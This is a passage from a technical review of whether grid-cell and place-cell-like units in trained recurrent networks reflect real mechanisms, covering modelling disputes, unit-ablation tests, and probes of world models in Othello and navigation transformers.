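|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Two coordinates | Rectangular lattices, borders, bands |
| Banino and colleagues | Very narrow place fields, head direction | Irregular grid-like patterns |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Broad place fields | Square lattices |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Place fields with a surround | Irregular patterns |
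| Sorscher and colleagues, activity never negative | Place fields with a surround | Triangular lattices |

The group's later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023), studied a recurrent network with 4,096 units and 512 simulated place cells. It also found that smoothed random noise had grid scores as high as those of Banino and colleagues' units. When the simulated animal walked beyond the walls of the training arena, most units in Banino and colleagues' LSTM froze at their last values. The 2023 paper's network kept working outside its training arena if training penalised large recurrent weights.

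Banino's and Sorscher's groups both chose the location, width and shape of each simulated place cell's field by hand, then trained their networks to reproduce the cells' activity. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the place cells as a teaching signal for exploring possible path-integrating circuits, not as a model of how grid cells develop in an animal.

### Why a surround favours a lattice

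A place field with a surround has a peak in the middle and a ring of negative values around it. Sorscher and colleagues made such fields by subtracting a broad bell curve from a narrow one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_1^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_1^2}} - \frac{e^{-\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_2^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the centre of place cell $i$, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the widths of the two curves. Dividing by the sums gives both curves the same total weight. The expression is called a difference of softmaxes.

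The hidden units have to produce all these fields through one layer of output weights, so training favours hidden patterns that account for as much of the target activity as possible. If the place cells cover the floor evenly, the best patterns are built from stripes. In a large room, the strength of stripes with wavelength $\lambda$ in the target is proportional to

$$F(\lambda) = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_1^2/\lambda^2} - e^{-2\pi^2\sigma_2^2/\lambda^2}$$

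For a plain bump without a surround, only the first term remains. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the values are:

| Wavelength | Plain bump | Bump with surround |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 78 cm | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 30 cm | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Stripes 3 m apart hardly vary across either bell curve, so the two curves cancel. Stripes 30 cm apart alternate within a single bump and average out. The surround therefore favours an intermediate wavelength, here 78 cm, and the hidden units' activity repeats at that distance. A bump without a surround favours the widest stripes that fit in the room. In a square room these run parallel to the walls, which explains the square lattices. Doubling the widths of both curves doubles the favoured wavelength, so the modeller's choice of field width also sets the grid spacing.

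Stripes of the right wavelength are equally useful in every direction, and without a further constraint the units mix them irregularly. Preventing negative activity favours mixtures that form a triangular lattice. Two perpendicular sets of stripes, each varying between −1 and 1, add up to a square lattice that varies between −2 and 2. Three such sets at 60 degrees to one another, with their crests meeting, add up to a triangular lattice that varies between −1.5 and 3. The triangular lattice has shallower negative parts relative to its peaks, so it loses less of its pattern than the square one when activity can't fall below zero.

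This argument does not involve velocity, and the single-layer network developed the same lattices without it. Path integration may still contribute to their alignment. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), models that only encode position efficiently produce triangular lattices that point in different directions, while path-integrating networks can produce a group of units with aligned lattices, as in the brain.

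### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to test how often networks that learn path integration develop grid-like units. They varied the type of recurrent unit, the activation function, the optimiser, the training target and the random seed. Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units.

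Their criterion was very lenient. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the main comparison. If one unit in 1,000 passes by chance, a network with 1,024 independent units has a 64% chance of containing at least one that passes ($1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 0.64$). The criterion therefore overcounts networks with grid cells, which makes the low count more convincing.

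Schaeffer and colleagues also concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which again favoured grids. The share of their networks that developed grid cells depends on this choice of settings, so it is not the probability that a typical path-integrating network develops them.

The choice of target had the largest effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found no lattices with Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates or plain bumps, and the difference of softmaxes was the only target that produced them with any regularity. The earlier papers had described a slightly different target, in which the two bell curves have equal heights, but their code used the softmaxes. Networks trained on the target as described did not develop grids. The stripe calculation explains why. If two curves are equally high but one is twice as wide, the wider one has four times the weight on a two-dimensional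 floor. The curves then no longer cancel for wide stripes, and the widest stripes dominate again.

According to the theory, other ratios of the two heights should work, but they seldom did. Of 1,086 runs in the promising range, one had better grid scores than the networks trained on softmaxes. Two more runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly.

Modest changes to the width of the fields could also make the grids disappear, and when grids did appear, their spacing depended on the width the modellers had chosen. Nearly every network had only one grid spacing, whereas a rat has several groups of grid cells, called modules, whose spacings increase by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated place cells more realistic by giving them several fields each and widths between 6 cm and 1 m, the networks still tracked position accurately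 but no longer developed grids.

This does not fully explain Cueva and Wei's lattices, which appeared in networks trained to output plain coordinates. The settings listed by Schaeffer and colleagues do not include noise inside the units or a penalty on activity, and either might matter. A test designed for triangular lattices would also miss most of the rectangular ones that Cueva and Wei found in square arenas.

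### The reply and what remains in dispute

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied within months in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argue that triangular grids appear robustly "precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and that the theory also predicts the failures. This is a reasonable defence of the theory. If the theory requires a surround and non-negative activity, even many failures without them do not count against it. A narrow range of working settings does not rule the model out either, since evolution could have found those settings.

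This is a weaker defence of the claim that made the work famous. Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", and the highlights of Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper mention path integration and non-negative firing but not the surround. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) object mainly to this way of presenting the results, but they also contest several of the findings.

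One disagreement concerns the width of the place fields. The reply reported that grids were robust for widths between 11 and 13 cm, while the earlier sweep had covered 8 to 20 cm. The reply's networks were also larger, with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their sweep at the larger size and found the same sensitivity to width. Both results can be true, because grids can form reliably within a 2 cm range of widths but not throughout a 12 cm range.

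The two groups also disagree about whether plain bumps can produce lattices. Sorscher's group released code that produced square lattices from them, using an LSTM similar to Banino and colleagues', with 50% dropout. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout or changed the optimiser or learning rate, the lattices disappeared but path integration was as good as before. They also trained simpler recurrent networks on plain bumps with widths from 5 to 50 cm, and the units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

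Even with the right target, non-negative activity did not select triangular lattices as cleanly as the theory predicts. It raised scores for triangular symmetry but raised scores for square symmetry more, and the networks developed both kinds of lattice.

The two groups agree on more than the tone of their papers suggests. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) call the surround essential and point out that a network without path integration can develop grids. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that path integration alone does not usually produce triangular grids. The harder question is whether the surround is realistic. Place cells' firing rates cannot fall below zero, so their firing has no such surround. Sorscher and colleagues interpret it as a property of the input to place cells, in which grid cells would excite the place cells with fields at the animal's position and inhibit those with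 fields nearby.

The unified theory for the origin of grid cells needs the firing fields of place cells to cover the floor evenly, but real ones cluster around walls, landmarks and rewards. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concludes that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks. Measuring the input to place cells would help settle this more than further simulations would.

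Comparisons with recorded neurons have not settled the dispute either. Sorscher and colleagues used their network's activity maps to predict those of 778 neurons from the entorhinal cortex of rats, and the network did almost as well as neurons from another rat. However, random maps with the same average and spatial correlations as the recordings also did almost as well. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete found that networks whose activity varied in more dimensions predicted recordings from mice better, perhaps because a regression has more patterns to combine. A close fit to recordings may therefore be weak evidence that a network shares the brain's mechanism.

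### Grid cells from stated principles

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggested that modellers should state which properties a spatial code needs and train for those directly. Their list included non-negative activity, consistent updating by movement, resistance to errors and the capacity to represent a very large number of positions. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues applied a version of this approach. They gave the network no position targets, and instead trained it to reach the same activity when different routes led to the same place and to keep the activity for different places distinct. Several modules of grid-like units appeared, which the supervised networks had not produced.

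Other researchers start from distance. They require that a small step $\Delta x$ change the pattern of activity $g$ by an amount proportional to its length, with the same factor $s$ everywhere and in every direction:

$$\lVert g(x+\Delta x) - g(x)\rVert \approx s\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert$$

Under conformal isometry, steps of equal length change the network's activity by equal amounts, wherever they start. On a straight track, a single unit with activity $\cos kx$ violates this, because a step near the peak changes the activity much less than a step halfway down. Adding a second unit with activity $\sin kx$ fixes this, because one unit changes quickly where the other changes slowly.

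In *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022), Xu and colleagues trained a network with this requirement. Its units formed triangular lattices, and it tracked position almost exactly for 30 steps without correction. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a control from this work in which networks trained on plain place fields without the requirement developed no lattices. In *On Conformal Isometry of Grid Cells* (2025), Xu and colleagues argue that a code that preserves local distances as well as possible will have a triangular pattern. *Hexagons all the way down* reports that 100% of the units in one model of this family were grid-like.

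Conformal isometry is also a modeller's choice, but it is easier to assess than a hand-made place field because it describes what the code is useful for and its equation does not specify a lattice. Each version still needs checking, because fixing the scale $s$ or the range of distances covered could determine the spacing much as the width of the place fields did.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, examined what the units do once they have formed. They sorted the units of a trained network by their activity maps and then pruned the connections between the groups. Velocity input went first to units with band-shaped fields, like those that Cueva and Wei had seen. The band units and grid-like units integrated it together, and the grid-like units passed on the position. Most earlier models had treated grid cells as the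 main integrators of velocity. A network trained on the same path-integration task but with a different target might divide these functions differently.

### The same checks for place-like units

The dispute is a reason to check, in any report of place-like units, how often the units appear across random seeds and settings and whether the training target already contained them.

Kanitscheider and Fiete's LSTM was trained to output two coordinates, neither of which peaks in the middle of the floor, so its place fields cannot be copies of its training target. Nobody knows whether the share of highly selective units would be stable if the network were retrained from twenty different sets of random weights, like the place-like units of Wang and colleagues, or as variable as their grid-like ones. The most useful result would be the share of selective units in each run. Counting the runs with at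 least one selective unit would repeat the problem of the lenient criterion.

By contrast, the decoder in Pettersen and colleagues' 2025 network favoured output units with single compact fields. The boundary-tuned recurrent units are more surprising because the decoder did not specify them.

Wang and colleagues' 2024 autoencoder is an intermediate case, because its target contained no place fields but the modellers chose how smoothly each sensory signal varied across the floor. In the grid-cell models, a similar choice of width set the grid spacing. If doubling the scale of the sensory patterns also doubled the size of the place fields, their size would reflect the simulated room and could not serve as a prediction about real place cells. Smoothed noise would be a useful comparison here too, because a smooth random map often has only one or two patches above a high threshold. An untrained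 network would be a stricter comparison.

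## Whether the place-like units do the work

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much place tuning arises without learning. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) made this comparison with image-recognition networks and found place-like units both before and after training. They also removed the best-tuned units and could still decode position from the rest.

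### Place-like units in image-recognition networks

Luo and colleagues built a virtual laboratory in which a simulated animal roams a square area. The animal looks in 24 evenly spaced directions at each of 289 locations, which gives 6,936 images. The researchers fed these images one at a time into three types of object-recognition network: two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer. These networks receive no movement signals and keep no memory of earlier images. The researchers tested two versions of each, one trained on photographs and one with random weights, and neither had been trained on images of the room.

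To measure how much the activity revealed about position, the researchers fitted linear decoders on all the views from some locations and tested them at the others. Decoders fitted on 30% of the locations (about 87) estimated the animal's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall much better than guessing at random or always naming the centre. Decoders using untrained networks also beat both strategies, although the untrained VGG-16 did worse than the trained one.

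Luo and colleagues then classified the units by criteria that researchers use for neurons. For example, a place field had to cover at least 10 pixels of a unit's map but no more than half of the area. Many units qualified as place-like, border-like or direction-tuned, and most of them combined several kinds of tuning.

Such units could arise from responses to visual patterns. Suppose a unit responds to large dark rectangles, and the laboratory has one dark door. The door looks large only when the animal stands near it and faces it. Averaged over all 24 directions, the unit's activity is still highest near the door, so it has a place field there. A unit with random weights responds to an arbitrary visual pattern, but that pattern is also more prominent from some places than others.

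This explanation is harder to apply to Kanitscheider and Fiete's LSTM, which receives much less information about place. Away from the walls, its only inputs are speed and heading, which can be the same anywhere on the floor. An untrained LSTM would probably have some units that respond near walls, where it receives touch signals. A stable field in the middle of the room would be harder to produce without learning. The paper's main text includes no untrained control, so it is unknown what share of the place-like units resulted from training.

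### Removing units and fitting a new decoder

To test whether the well-tuned units matter, Luo and colleagues ranked them by the strength of their tuning, removed the top-ranked ones and fitted a new decoder to the rest. Decoding hardly got worse, even when they removed a large share of the top-ranked units. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights hurt decoding more, but the remaining units could still be used to decode position. They concluded that place, border and head-direction cells have no privileged role in spatial cognition.

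The difficulty with this conclusion is the new decoder. Let $h_t$ be the network's activity and $m$ a list with a 0 for each removed unit and a 1 for each remaining one. If the original decoder has weights $W$ and offset $b$, there are two ways to measure the error after a removal:

$$E_{\text{fixed}} = \overline{\lVert W(m \odot h_t) + b - x_t\rVert^2}, \qquad E_{\text{refit}} = \min_{W',\,b'}\ \overline{\lVert W'(m \odot h_t) + b' - x_t\rVert^2}$$

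On the same data, the second error can never be larger than the first, because the new decoder could reuse the old weights. It can be much smaller. Suppose the activity of two units equals the rat's eastward position, and the original decoder uses only the first unit. Without that unit, the original decoder outputs zero wherever the rat goes, but a new decoder can use the second unit and make no errors.

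Refitting therefore tests whether the remaining units also contain the information, not which units the network uses to act. An image-recognition network has no output that reports position or controls movement, so removing units cannot disrupt any spatial behaviour. The short conference version by Luo and colleagues calls the removal "lesioning", but an animal with a brain lesion does not immediately receive a new readout fitted to its surviving neurons.

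### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the preprint with an assessment that called the findings important but the evidence "incomplete". In the eLife reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, three reviewers explain why. Several of their objections concern properties of real spatial cells that the networks lack:

- Place cells and head-direction cells keep working in the dark. A network that relies only on images would receive the same black image everywhere, so its place fields would vanish.
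- When a prominent landmark moves, head-direction cells rotate their preferred directions together, including cells that prefer to face away from the landmark. Units that each respond to their own visual feature would not do this.
- The border-like units seem to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle, whereas many border cells fire whichever way the animal faces.
- Only a small minority of the units had place fields without tuning to direction, and the published examples were less sharply tuned than real place cells.

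The third reviewer added that the criteria for place-like units seemed looser than the usual ones, such as the spatial information score of Skaggs and colleagues. The first reviewer suspected that the results depended on the room, because its walls had strong visual features that could identify a location. Rats and mice may also see too poorly to use these features the way the networks did.

The second reviewer asked why the study left out grid cells. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) had already reported grid-like activity in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks, so the argument might extend to grid cells. The reviewer also objected that training had turned the image-recognition networks into spatial ones. This objection is weaker, because only the decoders were trained on position, and the networks' own weights stayed fixed.

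The reviewers' most important objection is that the conclusions about the brain go too far. Arguing that place cells are a by-product of vision would require showing that they are no better tuned and no more reliable than the units of a purely visual network. There is also direct evidence that place cells affect behaviour. *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) reports that using light to activate a small number of place cells that encoded important locations was enough to bias the behaviour of mice performing a spatial memory task in a virtual environment.

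In their reply, Luo and colleagues call the paper a "cautionary tale". They say they proposed the networks as null models against which claims about special cell types should be tested, not as models of the brain. They planned to blur the images, vary the room and test for remapping, but eLife still listed the first version in July 2026.

The paper is useful as a warning that meeting the criteria for place cells is not evidence that a network has learned to navigate, if a network with random weights also meets them. The claim that place cells are superfluous still needs to be tested in a system that uses position for something.

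### Removing units from networks that track position

Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, carried out such a test on networks trained for path integration. They focused on the many entorhinal neurons that are neither clear grid cells nor clear border cells. In recordings of 620 neurons from 12 mice, they used one animal's neurons to predict another's firing maps. The neurons that fit neither type were at least as predictable across animals as grid cells, so their irregular firing is not just noise.

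The researchers then used the units of many recurrent networks to predict the same recordings. The best network had gated units with non-negative activity and was trained to output simulated place cells. It captured nearly all the variation that a model could be expected to explain.

Training consistently improved the predictions of individual neurons, but in most designs it made the distribution of grid scores less like that of the mice. The measure was the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. In the best design, training reduced the gap from 0.12 to 0.04, but when the same design was trained to output two coordinates instead of place cells, the gap was 0.52. A realistic share of grid-like units can therefore come partly from the architecture, and training on the wrong target can remove it.

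For the removal test, Nayebi and colleagues took the two best networks and deleted units with high grid or border scores:

| Units removed | Share of the layer | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Grid score above 0.3 | 21–24% | At most 1–4% |
| Border score above 0.5 | 16–20% | At most 1–4% |

When the researchers counted only units with very high scores as grid-like or border-like, deleting those units did about as much damage as deleting the same number of unlabelled units. With lower thresholds, grid-like units mattered slightly more than unlabelled ones in one network and slightly less in the other, an LSTM.

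This deletion test is better evidence than the refitted decoders, because it measures damage to the task the networks had learned. It suggests that neatly labelled units are not especially important in these networks. But the test is not very sensitive to differences between units when a network can lose a fifth of a layer with so little effect. Units just below the threshold also remain, and they may have much the same function as the deleted ones.

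Ranking units by a familiar measure such as grid score can also miss the ones that matter most. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a path-integrating network with 4,096 units in three simulated environments. They then silenced units by setting their incoming weights to zero, without retraining the network. Silencing the units with the highest grid scores did about as much damage as silencing random ones.

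The researchers also grouped the units by activity pattern and found 604, mostly with band-shaped fields, whose joint activity formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Parallel bands repeat at a fixed distance, so a position across them corresponds to an angle on a circle. Two sets of bands in different directions give two angles, which specify a point on a torus. Silencing 200 of these units, less than 5% of the network, almost abolished path integration. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 units with the highest grid scores, compared with about 89 expected by chance.

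How errors change over time after a unit is silenced can indicate what the unit does. Suppose the simulated animal moves 2 cm per step in a straight line. If damage to the output adds an error of 3 cm, the error stays at 3 cm from the first step to the 20th. If the damage makes the network register only 90% of each movement, the error grows from 0.2 cm after one step to 4 cm after 20. When Schøyen and colleagues silenced grid-like units, the error barely changed over time. They suggest that these units help to convert the internal position into place-cell activity and contribute less to updating it.

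These results come from networks trained on hand-made place cells, so they provide little evidence about whether real grid cells integrate movement. But they show that removing units can reveal large differences when the units are grouped by how they work together.

### Navigating without place fields, and scrambling them

Some networks navigate well without place-like units. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) trained agents to find an invisible reward in a maze with uniform-looking walls. With dense visual input, an LSTM agent succeeded in 93% of episodes although it lacked compact fields. An agent with random, fixed recurrent weights succeeded in 78% with the same input.

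Place-like units are therefore unnecessary for this task, but they could still be useful in Kanitscheider and Fiete's task, where the rat cannot see. Similarly, Pettersen and colleagues point out that although their network integrates movement without any grid-like units, grid cells could still be the brain's path integrator.

Lin and colleagues also built an agent that does develop place fields. It reduces what it sees to 16 features, each active about 2.5% of the time. When a feature becomes active, it starts a wave of activity along its own fixed chain of 71 units, and the wave's position shows how long ago the feature appeared. Two trained layers of 128 units each turn this activity into actions. These layers, called the decoder in the paper, are part of the agent, unlike the decoders that researchers fit afterwards. With this sparse input, the agent succeeded in 86% of episodes, compared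 with 56% for an LSTM.

To test whether the spatially tuned units affect behaviour, the researchers scrambled the output weights of 32 of the 128 units in the first decoder layer. When they scrambled the 32 units with the least spatial information, the agent still always reached the reward, in 1,065 frames on average. When they scrambled the 32 with the most, the success rate fell by 4.9% and the average path grew to 2,794 frames.

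The agent clearly depends on the second group, but perhaps not because of its spatial tuning. Lin and colleagues measured spatial information per time step instead of per spike:

$$I_{\text{step}} = \sum_i p_i\,r_i\,\log_2\frac{r_i}{r} = r \times I$$

Here $r$ is a unit's average activity and $I$ is its per-spike score. In four equally visited bins, a unit with activities of 8, 0, 0 and 0 scores 2 bits per spike and 4 bits per step. A unit with activities of 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 has an equally sharp field but scores only 0.4 bits per step. The lowest-ranked units may therefore include many weak or silent units, and scrambling their outputs would do little harm whatever their tuning. A fairer comparison would match the two groups for average activity and the size of their output weights.

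Scrambling the connections from these units can also impair the agent more than silencing the units, because a misleading signal can be worse than none. If a unit active in the western corridor normally promotes a left turn, scrambling may make it promote a right turn there. The longer paths therefore show that the connections matter, but not how well the agent would navigate without the units.

### Which claims each test supports

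| Test | Claim it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Map the units of an untrained network | Tuning can arise without learning | How much training adds |
| Remove units and fit a new decoder | Other units also contain the information | Which units the network uses |
| Find a network that succeeds without place-like units | The task does not require them | What such units do in other networks |
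| Remove units and leave the rest unchanged | The output depends on those units | What information they contribute |
| Scramble the units' output weights | Behaviour depends on their particular connections | Whether place tuning is the reason |
| Change the units' activity to match another place | The network treats their activity as information about position | Whether other units contribute the same information |

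The last test is the most specific, because it predicts the direction and size of the error as well as its presence. Robinson and colleagues ran a partial version of it in the brain. The memory transplants between blind agents were less specific, because they replaced the whole hidden state.

### The missing experiment

In the main text of their paper, Kanitscheider and Fiete report no experiment that silences or changes hidden units. Their localisation-only network would be the simplest one to start with, because it has stable fields in one familiar room.

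Part of the result can be calculated in advance. The reported position is a weighted sum of the hidden units' activities, so changing the activity of a group of units $S$ immediately shifts it by

$$\Delta \hat{x}_t = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\Delta h_{i,t}$$

where $w_i$ contains unit $i$'s two output weights. This shift would occur even if the rest of the network ignored those units. The later steps are more informative, because by then the change has had time to spread through the recurrent connections.

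A suitable experiment would have three stages:

1. **Choose the units.** Use one set of walks to find the 26 most place-selective units, about a tenth of the network. Choose 26 unselective units with similar variation in activity and similar output weights for comparison.
2. **Silence them.** On new walks, hold each chosen unit at its average activity. Zero would be a poor substitute, because it may be an unusual value for a particular unit. Measure the position error first with the original output weights and then with refitted ones. If refitting removes the error, the remaining units contain the missing information, but the original output did not use it fully.
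3. **Shift them.** Wait until the network has located the rat accurately at a point A. Then replace the activities and memory-cell values of the place-like units with values recorded at another point B. Changing the activities alone would not be enough, because the memory cells would soon restore the old values.

Suppose B is 20 cm east of A. If the place-like units hold the position estimate that the network updates, the reported position should move about 20 cm east and stay that far off as the rat walks on. Touching a north–south wall should correct the error, and touching an east–west wall should correct it much less.

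If the units contribute to the output but not to the network's memory of position, the reported position should jump and then return within a few steps, even without a wall contact. If the position estimate is spread across many units, the shift should be partial. Its size can be measured as

$$f = \frac{(\hat{x}_{\text{shifted}} - \hat{x}_{\text{original}})\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

where $d$ is the displacement from A to B. A shift of 15 cm in the right direction would give $f = 0.75$. With 1,000 test trials, as in the original study, even a small effect would be measurable. If $f$ varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of its mean would be only about 0.016.

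Several controls are necessary because the network may never naturally produce a mixture of activity from A and B, and could respond to one unpredictably. Inserting values from another visit to A should change little. Replacing the entire hidden state with one from B would show the largest shift to expect. Replacing only the values of the 26 unselective units with those from B would show whether place-like units have a special role. Shifts of 5, 10 and 20 cm should produce proportionate errors.

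In the network trained in 100 rooms, some of the less selective units appear to help identify the room. If so, silencing them should mainly affect room identification, while silencing the place-like units should mainly increase the position error. If silencing one group had the same effects as silencing the other, a unit's rate map would be a poor guide to its role in this network.

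## What this implies for reading world models in other networks

In the navigation studies, the researchers always knew where the simulated animal was. They could draw a rate map, fit a decoder or plan an intervention because position was the obvious variable to look for. For most networks, nobody has a list of the variables that matter. Board games, street maps and puzzles are useful intermediate cases because researchers know the true state but never train the network to report it.

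### Reading and editing a game board

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games written as lists of squares. The network received neither the rules nor the board. After training, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still made illegal moves just 0.02% of the time.

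The researchers then trained decoders to predict from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best linear decoder misclassified about 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. A decoder with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board state decoded from its activity, Li and colleagues altered that activity until the decoder's output changed for one square. If the network relies on the decoded board, its predicted moves should then be legal on the new board. Measured against the new board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the intervention and 0.12 after. For boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 2.59 and 0.06. This kind of evidence is still missing for Kanitscheider and Fiete's place-like units.

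The poor result of the linear decoder turned out to depend on how the researchers had described the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear decoder works well if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of predicting its colour. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

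$$c = m \times t$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals this product, so a linear decoder for colour can fail even when the network represents both $m$ and $t$ linearly. The first researchers knew every rule of the game and the colour of every disc, but they chose to decode colour and missed the simpler code.

The basic finding holds in more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. Without labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar features to one another.

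### Places named in text

Language models trained on ordinary text also contain spatial information. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fitted linear decoders that predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activity at the end of its name. *More than Correlation* (2023) describes a similar experiment on DeBERTa-v2, in which the decoding error fell through the early layers and levelled off around the 12th of 24.

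The model can store these coordinates in its weights because the location of a city like Paris is fixed, whereas the navigating LSTM has to update its position estimate at every step.

A low average error can also come from coarse information. If the activity identified only the country, a decoder could place both Lyon and Marseille in the middle of France and be wrong by only a few hundred kilometres, which is a small error on a world map. Fitting the decoder on some countries and testing it on others would help show whether the activity contains a common coordinate system. To show that the model uses the coordinates, researchers would need to change them and check, for example, whether the model then gives different answers about which of two cities is further north.

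### Good directions and an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and the compass direction of every move. They trained some networks on shortest routes, others on shortest routes with varying street lengths, and others on random walks. Nearly all the networks' predicted next moves were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

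Legal next moves are weak evidence of a map, as a simple game shows. Two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and they continue until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random and remembers nothing makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations in two ways:

- **Compression.** Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, must allow the same continuations. The researchers generated continuations that the network considered likely after one route and checked whether it also considered them likely after the other.
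- **Distinction.** Two routes that lead to different situations must allow different continuations. The researchers checked whether the network accepted the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

All the networks did poorly on compression, and only the one trained on random walks did well on distinction. The researchers drew the map implied by that network's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network lacked a coherent map, rather than just making occasional mistakes.

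That control assumes that errors occur at random, but a network that loses track of its position would make them in clusters. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity there and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting pattern let them identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

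To test whether the network uses these patterns, they chose two intersections one move from the same goal but in different directions, then subtracted the pattern for the current intersection and added the pattern for the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the network's next move was correct for the other intersection. Without the edit it never chose that move, and with random intersection patterns it did so in 8% of cases. The network's activity also encoded the streets. Given the activity at an intersection and a legal move, a linear decoder identified the next intersection 89% of the time.

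The network had a good map but sometimes the wrong position on it. Most of the variation among its 4,516 intersection patterns lies in only 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap and activating one partly activates others, which researchers call superposition. On long journeys, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can take over. The routes used to draw the map had a median distance of 32 moves between start and goal, while training routes started about 9 moves from the goal.

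Adding the correct intersection's pattern after every move raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, removing about two thirds of the failures. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Position errors therefore explain most of the illegal moves in the first test, but other problems may contribute to the rest.

The correction applies only to the random-walk network. The table combines results from both studies. The detours replaced three quarters of the network's moves with the legal moves it rated least likely.

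| Training routes | Compression score (1 is perfect) | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 12.7% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 17.1% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 51% |

The network that gave almost perfect directions had one of the poorest maps. This is plausible, because shortest routes seldom include what lies beyond a wrong turn. For the networks trained on such routes, the original conclusion still looks right.

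Kanitscheider and Fiete's generalised task combines mapping and localisation in the same way. A large error in a new room does not alone show whether the network recorded the walls poorly or recorded them well but estimated its position wrongly.

### What carries over to a new task

A network might use a world model for the task it was trained on and still not apply it to anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training networks further on small new tasks. Suppose an agent moves along a line of five positions, starting from the first. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. The researchers gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences and looked at its answers on others. Two scores summarise the results over many such tasks:

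$$R = \Pr(\hat y = \hat y' \mid \text{same state}), \qquad D = 1 - \Pr(\hat y = \hat y' \mid \text{different states})$$

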